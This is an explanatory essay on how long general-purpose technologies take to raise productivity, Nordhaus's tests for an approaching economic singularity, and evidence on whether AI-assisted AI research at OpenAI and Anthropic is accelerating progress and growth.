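
| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
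| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

In non-Western countries, the adoption lag shortened by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. At that rate, a technology invented about 65 years after another would have half the lag. Western countries already adopted technologies sooner, and their lags shortened more slowly.

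Faster arrival did not lead to equal use. Comin and Mestieri estimated that non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for differences in income, and that the gap was wider for newer technologies. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In their model, differences in when technologies arrived and how much people used them account for about three-quarters of that increase, with use mattering more in the twentieth century.

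Newer technologies don't always spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* gives average lags of two years for 4G mobile networks, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. The dates are debatable. The lag for electric cars starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving them in the 1890s. But solar panels and electric cars had to become much cheaper, and they compete with power stations and vehicles that last for many years.

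The same paper estimates that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones. Its data count people within range of a 4G network, whether or not they own a phone, so the estimate is weak evidence that the gap in use has closed.

Technologies also spread slowly within the United States. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025) found that 56% of the most economically important technologies came from Silicon Valley or the north-eastern cities between Boston and Washington. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues looked for phrases that appeared in several patents but had not existed before 1970, then used Wikipedia to pick out 1,286 that described technologies, such as cloud computing and machine learning. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned these technologies.

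The geographical concentration of these jobs fell by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that pace, the jobs would take about 54 years to spread evenly across the country:

10 years / 0.185 ≈ 54 years

This is an extrapolation, and a technology can transform an economy without creating an equal share of jobs in every town. Most of the jobs that spread involved using the technology, while research and production jobs stayed near where it was developed.

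The work also slowly opened to more people. When a technology emerged, 57.1% of the jobs advertised required a college degree, and 30 years later 50.2% did. Kalyani and colleagues found signs that this happened because technologies became more standardised and easier to use, rather than because workers gained training or experience. Their data leave out jobs that the technologies destroyed. The data may also miss some later jobs, because employers stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted.

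### Which causes of delay could shrink

The time a technology needs to improve has probably shrunk the most. American power stations burned 7.3 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902, 3.4 pounds in 1917 and 1.5 pounds in 1932, according to Edquist and Henrekson. One Swedish company's electric motors fell in price by about 70% between 1919 and 1929, or by roughly half after adjusting for deflation. Computer prices fell much faster than that.

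The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) reports that Crafts expected AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity had. He thought rich countries had become better at exploiting inventions because they had more scientific expertise, spent more on research and had better capital markets. He also noted that machine-learning systems are designed to improve over time. These are good reasons to expect better and cheaper AI, but they don't imply that a hospital can reorganise its wards any faster.

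Replacing old equipment takes less time when the new technology is mostly software, like ChatGPT, than when it needs a new building, as electric motors often did. AI that controls robots or vehicles will face more of the delay that electric motors did. Old equipment doesn't always slow adoption, though. British mines and cotton mills, which already had good steam engines, were slow to electrify, but the American industries that had used the most steam switched quickly.

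Reorganisation is harder to speed up. It took about ten years in American factories near cheap hydroelectric power, and at least five to seven years in large firms that bought computers. The two figures measure different things, but they give little sign that reorganisation has become much faster. New firms have less to reorganise, but they need time to grow.

Skills matter partly because a technology can arrive before people can use it well. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster if they had better-educated people, more open trade and experience with the previous technology. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) also lists poor management among the things that slow adoption. People need less training to use a chatbot than they did to use an early computer, since a chatbot responds to ordinary language.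 But someone who uses one to draft a contract must still be able to judge whether the contract is good.

Regulation and other institutions could shorten or lengthen a lag. European and American firms could buy much the same computers in the late 1990s, but productivity growth rose in the United States and fell in the European Union. Edquist and Henrekson report that retailing, wholesale trade and finance accounted for 0.90 points of a 1.1-point gap in growth. They suggest that the United States may have been quicker to make the necessary political and institutional changes. That explanation is uncertain, but the comparison shows that the lag depends on the country as well as the technology.

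Measurement problems affect when economists notice a gain, and they may have hidden part of the earlier ones. The economist John Kendrick estimated that total factor productivity in the 1920s grew more slowly in American electrical machinery than in manufacturing as a whole, even though that industry made the new technology. After adjusting Swedish prices for the quality of motors, Edquist found that output per worker in Sweden's electrical machinery industry grew by about 12% a year. Better price data would probably make electricity's effect look larger, but it doesn't shorten the lag, because these gains also date from the 1920s.

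### Counting only the successes

Economists usually decide that a technology is general-purpose after it has transformed an economy. Edquist and Henrekson acknowledge this "ex post bias" and say clear criteria for judging technologies in advance would be very useful. The larger samples have a similar problem. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies represent all those invented over two centuries, but they chose major ones with data from many rich and poor countries, which ruled out inventions that few people ever used.

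An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 10 out of 100 promising inventions will eventually transform the economy. Two of those 10 have a visible effect within five years, and none of the other 90 do. After five years, 98 inventions have shown no effect, and 8 of them will still succeed. The chance of success for an invention with a slow start is therefore

8 / 98 ≈ 8%

compared with 10% at the beginning. A slow start is slightly bad news. But a historian who studied only the 10 successes would find that 8 of them had started slowly, and might conclude that a slow start was a good sign.

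A list of technologies that have already raised productivity may also make the typical wait look too short, because it leaves out those that will raise it later. Long lags are missing for recent technologies too. Norway introduced 4G in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country can have a recorded 4G lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still lack 4G don't appear at all. This probably exaggerates how much lags have shortened. It is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because lags were already falling among technologies invented before 1900, which have had more than a century to reach the slowest countries.

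## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

No economy has gone through a singularity, so the economist William Nordhaus built a model of one and worked out which signs should appear beforehand. He looked for six of them in American data up to about 2015. Two were weakly present and four were absent or ambiguous, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. Newer figures mostly support his conclusion, although workers' share of income has recently fallen much faster than before.

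Nordhaus asked when rapid progress in computing would speed up the whole economy. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things, both in what people buy and in how firms produce it.

### What people buy: the Baumol effect

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, the elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people increase their purchases of the first relative to the second. Suppose a household spends half its money on computing and half on haircuts, and the relative price of computing halves.

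| Elasticity of substitution | Computing bought, relative to haircuts | Computing's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls from 50% to 41% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Stays at 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | Rises from 50% to 67% |

With an elasticity below one, the household buys more computing but spends a smaller share of its money on it and a larger share on haircuts, which don't get cheaper. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. It slows growth because the industries that improve least make up a growing share of the economy. An elasticity above one has the opposite result, which Nordhaus calls "Baumol's cost euphoria".

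Growth has a limit even in the euphoria case. If productivity grows by 10% a year in computing and not at all in haircuts, total consumption can't grow faster than 10% a year, even if people eventually spend everything on computing. Growth would also take a long time to reach that limit. In Nordhaus's example, computers start at 2% of spending and the elasticity is 1.25. After ten years their share is 2.6%, which raises annual consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

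American spending has mostly followed Baumol's pattern. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for up to 90 kinds of goods and services and found that those whose relative prices fell between 1929 and 2012 tended to take a shrinking share of spending. The effect on growth was tiny, about −0.1% a year. Internet access was one exception, since it became cheaper but took a rapidly growing share. From 1990 to 2013 the overall pattern reversed, though the reversal was too weak to rule out chance.

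### How firms produce: capital that replaces labour

Only the production side can produce a singularity in the model. Output, *Y*, comes from labour, *L*, and capital, *K*, and each unit of capital becomes more effective over time, as computers do. If *A* is that effectiveness and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a standard form of the production function is

*Y* = [*a* × (*A* × *K*)^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

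The constant *a* sets the weight of capital. The economy saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in more capital. Output then grows as follows:

growth of *Y* = capital's share of income × (growth of *A* + growth of *K*) + labour's share × growth of *L*

Effective capital, *A* × *K*, grows much faster than labour, so what happens to capital's share decides what happens to growth.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income | Growth |
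|---|---|---|
| Below one | Falls towards zero | Slows until output per worker stops growing |
| Exactly one | Stays the same | Settles at a steady rate |
| Above one | Rises towards 100% | Accelerates without limit |

If the elasticity is below one, extra computing is worth less and less because there aren't enough people to do the rest of the work. If it is above one, capital can eventually produce almost everything, including more capital, as when robots build robots. If each robot also becomes 10% more effective every year, the robots can build their successors faster and faster, even though the saving rate and the pace of technological improvement stay constant.

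### A slow start, then a take-off

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more effective each year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year, so workers were getting richer even though they received a tiny share of total income.

A hypothetical economy of the same kind shows how slowly the process begins. It saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital earning 30% of income.

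| Year | Growth if elasticity is 0.8 | Growth if elasticity is 1 | Growth if elasticity is 1.25 | Capital's share if elasticity is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 30% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 36% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 8.9% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 17% | 71% |
| 70 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 43% | 90% |

In the model economy heading for a singularity, growth rises by only one percentage point in the first ten years. US productivity growth rose by about as much after 1995, but that computer-driven revival faded after a decade. An observer in year 10 could easily mistake the start of a singularity for an ordinary boom. A real singularity would probably start even more slowly, because the model assumes that all capital improves as fast as computers do, and most real capital is things like buildings and vehicles.

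This model of a singularity therefore predicts a slow start. Growth also changes slowly at first when the elasticity is below one, so small early effects can neither rule out a singularity nor support one.

The take-off needs an enormous amount of effective capital. For capital's share to rise from 30% to 80% with an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must increase by a factor of

[(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.3 / 0.7)]^5 ≈ 71,000

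The invented economy takes about 60 years to do this. With an elasticity of 1.08, the factor would be about 12 trillion, and reaching it would take about 160 years even if effective capital grew just as fast. A small difference in the elasticity can therefore move the date by a century.

### Six signs to look for

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
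| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
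| Productivity is speeding up outside the computer industry because statisticians have missed improvements in computers | Negative | – |

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson was even more critical of the model than Nordhaus was. He counted four of its six predictions as rejected, and thought the best estimates put the elasticity below one. But he said it was far from the only possible model of a singularity. He praised it for making testable predictions, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

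The six tests are not fully independent. For example, economists use a rising capital share as part of the evidence when they estimate the elasticity, so the first and third tests share some data.

Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour fall on both sides of one. Nordhaus cites one estimate of about 1.25 and another, for American manufacturing, of 0.7. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology favoured capital and labour equally, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady drift in favour of one of them. The same data are therefore consistent with both a singularity and stagnation. Computers and software seem to have replaced other kinds of capital fairly easily over the long run, but Nordhaus's estimate for computers since 2000 is only 0.60.

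**Productivity and the amount of capital.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has newer figures for the second and fourth tests and for the growth of information capital. All rates below are per year, and the last column ends in 2024 for hardware and software.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total factor productivity | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
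| Growth of capital relative to output | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | −0.1% |
| Growth of computer hardware in use | 28.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Growth of software in use | 13.9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 10.6% |

Total factor productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous period, but more slowly than in 2000–07. Its growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

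A singularity should also make the ratio of capital to output rise faster and faster. Nordhaus found that it had been falling slowly. The bureau's measure gives more weight to equipment that wears out quickly, such as computers, so it should be more likely to show a singularity. Even so, the ratio by that measure rose more slowly after 2007 and has fallen slightly since 2019, so this test, like the other, is still negative.

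**Capital's share of income.** This sign has become stronger. Nordhaus counted all income that doesn't go to workers as capital's share. Workers received 53.0% of the income from American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since records began in 1947, so capital's share was 47.0%. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. The projected date for that depends almost entirely on which years we extrapolate from.

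| Trend | Rise in capital's share per year | Year it would reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960 to late 2026 | 0.2 points | About 2190 |
| Nordhaus's estimate for the whole economy since 2000 | 0.47 points | About 2097 |
| Early 2025 to mid-2026 | 2 points | About 2043 |

The first row uses the figure of 66.2% for workers' share in late 1960 from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The last row uses the L.A. Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026), which reports a fall from 55.3% to 52.8% in five quarters. Those figures predate a revision, and five quarters are far too few to establish a trend. Workers' share had stayed mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

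The recent fall may also have little to do with AI. The economist Gregory Daco attributes it largely to productivity gains that came before the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Weaker competition between firms can also raise profits, and with them capital's share, without making capital any better at replacing workers. Nordhaus warned that economists didn't understand why capital's share was rising.

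Wages help distinguish these explanations, because in the model they should grow faster as the singularity approaches. In Nordhaus's figures, real wage growth in private business fell from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–13. Real hourly pay, including benefits, rose only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A falling workers' share combined with slow wage growth doesn't look much like the model's singularity.

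One of Nordhaus's tests is information capital's share of all capital. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property products (which include software and research) rose from 4.6% of American private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that rate, they would take almost another 140 years to reach 80%.

More recent figures don't show a take-off. Intellectual property products alone rose from 14.6% of business capital in 2020 to 15.1% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). These percentages are higher than the earlier ones partly because they leave out housing.

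The value of the capital stock may be a poor guide to how much firms depend on software. Using the same government data, Poleg calculates that intellectual property products made up 40.5% of new business investment in 2024. They remain a small part of the stock because they lose value quickly, while a warehouse can last for decades. An economy could therefore rely on software for most of its production and still have most of its wealth in buildings.

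One of Nordhaus's tests looked for improvements in computers that official statistics had missed. If an airline's computers improve faster than the official figures show, the airline will seem to be carrying more passengers with the same equipment, so its measured total factor productivity will rise. Nordhaus reasoned that if this were happening across the economy, productivity growth would speed up in many industries that use computers. He found no general acceleration up to 2014. Makers of computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 7.6% a year from 1987, but their growth had slowed too.

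This test can't detect missed improvements in what consumers buy. Nordhaus estimated that information technology bought by consumers was worth about 2.5% of national output, and that its productivity growth could be understated by at most 10% a year. He put the effect on national productivity growth at 0.025% a year, but his figures imply ten times as much:

2.5% × 10% = 0.25%

A quarter of a percentage point matters when growth is 1% a year, but it is much too small to hide a singularity.

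### Could the tests miss a singularity?

Detailed figures for the capital that American firms use are published late and stop at 2024, so they miss the sharpest change. Investment in computers, adjusted for prices, fell by 7.3% in 2023, then rose by 19.5% in 2024 and 49.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026). One year of such growth has little effect on a stock of capital built up over many years, but several in a row would change the results of the fourth and fifth tests.

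The model relies on information capital getting steadily cheaper relative to its performance. But the official price index for business computers rose by 5% in the year to early 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). A chip shortage could explain the increase, as could improvements in AI hardware that the index misses. If the shortage is temporary, the current rise is weak evidence about prices over the next twenty years.

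Critics can also object that Nordhaus drew straight lines through a process that should bend upwards. How much this matters depends on what we extrapolate. Suppose an economist in year 10 of the invented economy with an elasticity of 1.25 extends the trends of the first decade.

| Trend extended from years 0–10 | Predicted year | Actual year in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches 20% | About 150 | About 54 |
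| Capital's share reaches 80% | About 78 | About 59 |

Extrapolating the growth rate gives an answer that is off by almost a century, while extrapolating capital's share is off by about 20 years. Nordhaus sensibly used capital's share, so if the rest of the model is right, this objection shortens his estimate but doesn't overturn it.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* agreed that Nordhaus's tests counted against an early singularity but still gave one a meaningful chance. The commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology changes. His model also assumes that capital improves at a constant rate, which leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research.

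The most serious difficulty is that AI may change the elasticity. Nordhaus says there is no reason for it to stay constant. It is an average over many kinds of work, and a machine can change one of them completely. In the nineteenth century, employers paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add up several columns of figures at once. Adding machines then replaced them. If AI did the same to most jobs, an elasticity estimated from 1948–2014 data would be of little use.

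### Multiplying human work or replacing it

An early reader of the paper told Nordhaus that the singularity sounded like a continuation of past trends. Machines could already fly and do complicated calculations without having made people obsolete, and businesses had taken years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Nordhaus accepted these facts but thought a singularity would be different in kind, because it would replace human intelligence, which earlier machines couldn't supply, rather than multiply human work as steam and electricity had.

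He used pilots as an example. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the number of flights per pilot, but if the aircraft needs no pilot, the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. By this argument, we can learn little from the history of steam and electricity about a machine that can do a whole job without people.

The argument is strong for a single job but weaker for an industry. A drone still needs people to maintain it and plan its missions, and their number will limit how many flights are possible until machines can do their jobs too. New work also appears as old work disappears. Nordhaus thought that superintelligent machines (much cleverer than people at almost everything) could learn new tasks faster than people could invent them, but he called this highly speculative.

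In software development, AI has increased the amount of code that developers write far more than the amount of software they release, because people still do much of the work in between. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 there, far below the level that Nordhaus's singularity requires.

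## When AI does AI research: could effects arrive faster?

Nordhaus's model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. This feedback might be stronger than in chip design, because AI can do a larger share of the research. AI might also do some of the reorganising that delayed the gains from electric motors and computers. AI research got faster in 2025 and 2026, probably in part because of AI. There is much less evidence that faster research will soon speed up the economy.

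In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while people were installing them, but the effect faded once most buildings had them. An invention has a longer-lasting effect if it keeps leading to other inventions, as the dynamo did, or makes research more productive, as the microscope did. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development in general, which would make AI at least partly like a microscope.

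The case for faster reorganisation is more speculative. AI might ease staff shortages like those that troubled early users of microelectronics. A system that can write software, plan a new procedure and teach people to follow it could supply some of the missing expertise to every firm at once. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, AI also did much of the extra reviewing that its use had created, but managers first had to decide that a person didn't have to check everything. AI may do little to speed up such decisions, especially where some employees could lose their jobs.

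### When automated research accelerates

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate. Automated production is the simpler case. Suppose machines do all the work in an economy, including making more machines. The economy saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, then

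growth = 20% × *A* − 5%

With *A* at 0.5, the economy grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles *A*, growth rises to 15% and stays there. If *A* doubles again, growth rises to 35%. In an economy that needs workers, growth would fall back after each improvement, because extra machines add less output when there is nobody to run them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that fully automating production would have a dramatic effect even without automated research, because machines could then reproduce themselves.

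Automated research is harder to analyse because ideas usually get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. With no extra people or computers, this progress would keep accelerating if

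*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which researchers' yearly efficiency gains increase when efficiency is 1% higher, leaving aside help from AI. It is below one if ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe AI's help: 1% more efficiency makes AI *b*% more capable, and 1% more capability increases the yearly gains by *c*%. As in the research equation for chips, the help from better tools must outweigh the growing difficulty.

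Two invented cases show how close the outcomes can be.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* + *b* × *c* | Time each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps somewhat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% longer than the one before |
| AI helps more | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 7% less than the one before |

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. A ten-point improvement would therefore make research about 2.4 times as productive, while a self-sustaining acceleration would need about four times:

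1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 and 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0

The feedback was too weak by this estimate, but getting stronger. Two of the researchers called the calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models.

An acceleration could stop after it starts if AI helps with only some parts of research and people have to do the rest, or if laboratories run short of good data or of computers for experiments. According to the METR note, the evidence is not overwhelming for any of these limits, and a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

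Some research also has to happen in order. If a project needs ten experiments and each depends on the result of the last, a million AI researchers may finish it only slightly sooner than a hundred. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though possibly a later one.

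Davidson and colleagues model the whole economy, including how higher output funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That would be much faster than the microprocessor's 24-year lag, and it would not require AI to take over most jobs first. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which no company had achieved by late 2026.

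### OpenAI's record of pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers then train the model with other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each loss can be converted into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

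| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Gains of a few percentage points in accuracy came with very large changes in what the models could do. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the expectation in the last row is an extrapolation.

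*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take just under one at the later rate.

The figure of seven probably exaggerates how much research sped up, partly because pretraining had improved so little before 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, the average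 over the whole period is a better guide. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI was using a model with a loss of 0.76 sometime in 2026, so loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before February 2026.

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

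Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Starting with GPT-4o, the company divided text into longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this change, the figures would understate the progress made in 2024. That would make the earlier line too flat, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly after February 2026.

Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that had much more reinforcement learning. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean a sevenfold change in how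 fast AI becomes more capable.

OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because its models' results in mathematics arrived suddenly. The comparison is partly sound, since researchers in both fields have missed simple ideas for years. But a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, while testing a new training method means running experiments, some on a great many computers.

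### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR found that the models' test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.

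METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, reports Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This is stronger evidence of feedback than OpenAI's loss figures, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

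The gains from AI are smaller for the finished model than for the individual researcher. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company was producing eight times as much code per person by 2026, and that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Yet the models improved only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the figures for productivity, code output and model improvement cover different periods. Still, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among software developers.

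A one-time doubling of the pace also differs from a self-sustaining acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, argues that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and may have had the same cause. If so, each company sped up once, and AI assistance need not explain either change.

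METR would presumably reply that such a breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted, and that AI's contribution has grown over time. A second doubling at Anthropic would be hard to explain as a late copy of OpenAI's.

Test scores may also exaggerate progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI could reliably complete only much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on tests had implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026. Real projects are messier than tests, which need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

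### Weak links

Faster AI research speeds up the economy only if the models also get better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training software more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs need. A model could improve very quickly at narrow tasks without becoming much better at running a hospital. US productivity growth did not pick up in the year to the third quarter of 2026, although OpenAI's loss was falling faster than ever. A year is too short for new models to change most firms, so this is weak evidence against a later effect, but the loss figures aren't evidence of faster economic growth either.

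The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that even very capable AI would still be unable to do some tasks, and that these weak links would limit output. Their argument depends on tasks being complements, meaning that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. For example, a hypothetical job might consist of ten necessary tasks that each take a person an hour.

| Tasks that AI does instantly | Hours of human work per job | Output, compared with before | Yearly growth if the change takes 20 years |
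|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times | 12% |
| 10 | 0 | No limit set by labour | – |

If AI does nine of ten tasks perfectly, output can rise tenfold at most. Making the AI faster or cleverer at those nine tasks then adds nothing. Even the tenfold gain requires everyone to move to the tenth task, which would be impossible if that task were surgery and most workers were clerks.

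Still, a tenfold increase over 20 years is growth of 12% a year. Weak links therefore don't rule out a long period of very fast growth, but they prevent growth from accelerating without limit until AI can do every task.

Growth depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. If it took over three of the ten tasks, output would rise by 43%, because each job would need seven hours instead of ten. Spread over 20 years, that is 1.8% a year, no faster than the growth people are used to. Over two years, it is almost 20% a year.

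This helps to explain why, in the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70% of them. The result is a serious argument that growth could take off before AI can do everything. But the model is a simulation, and firms would have to change much faster than they did with electricity or computers.

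### Forecasts from 0.1 points to 30% a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, gives those of the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, the investment manager ARK Invest and the research group Epoch AI. The other two come from OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

| Who | Growth forecast | Time for the economy to double |
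|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | AI adds about 0.1 points a year over the next few years | About 33 years, if growth would otherwise be 2% |
| ARK Invest | 7% a year is plausible | 10 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something like 10–15% a year | 5–7 years |
| Epoch AI | Could exceed 20% a year, under certain conditions | Under 4 years |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | Could reach 30% a year or more | Under 3 years |

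Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop reads this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in ten years would need only 15%. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells AI, and ARK invests in new technology, so they have an interest in high forecasts, though they could still be right.

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think double-digit growth in rich countries is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. Their view still leaves room for AI to have a large effect. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year:

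2^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 4.7%

At 10% a year, the same economy would be four times as large after 15 years, and at 30% it would be 51 times as large. So AI could double people's incomes in 15 years, far faster than American incomes have recently grown, yet most of the forecasts in the table would still be much too high.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. Today, an economy that doubles its output can buy twice as many machines but can't quickly double its workforce. If AI could do people's work, the economy could use the extra output to build more computers and run more AI workers. Some of them would do research, so doubling all the inputs would more than double output. Switching from human to AI labour within a few years would also produce a burst of growth.

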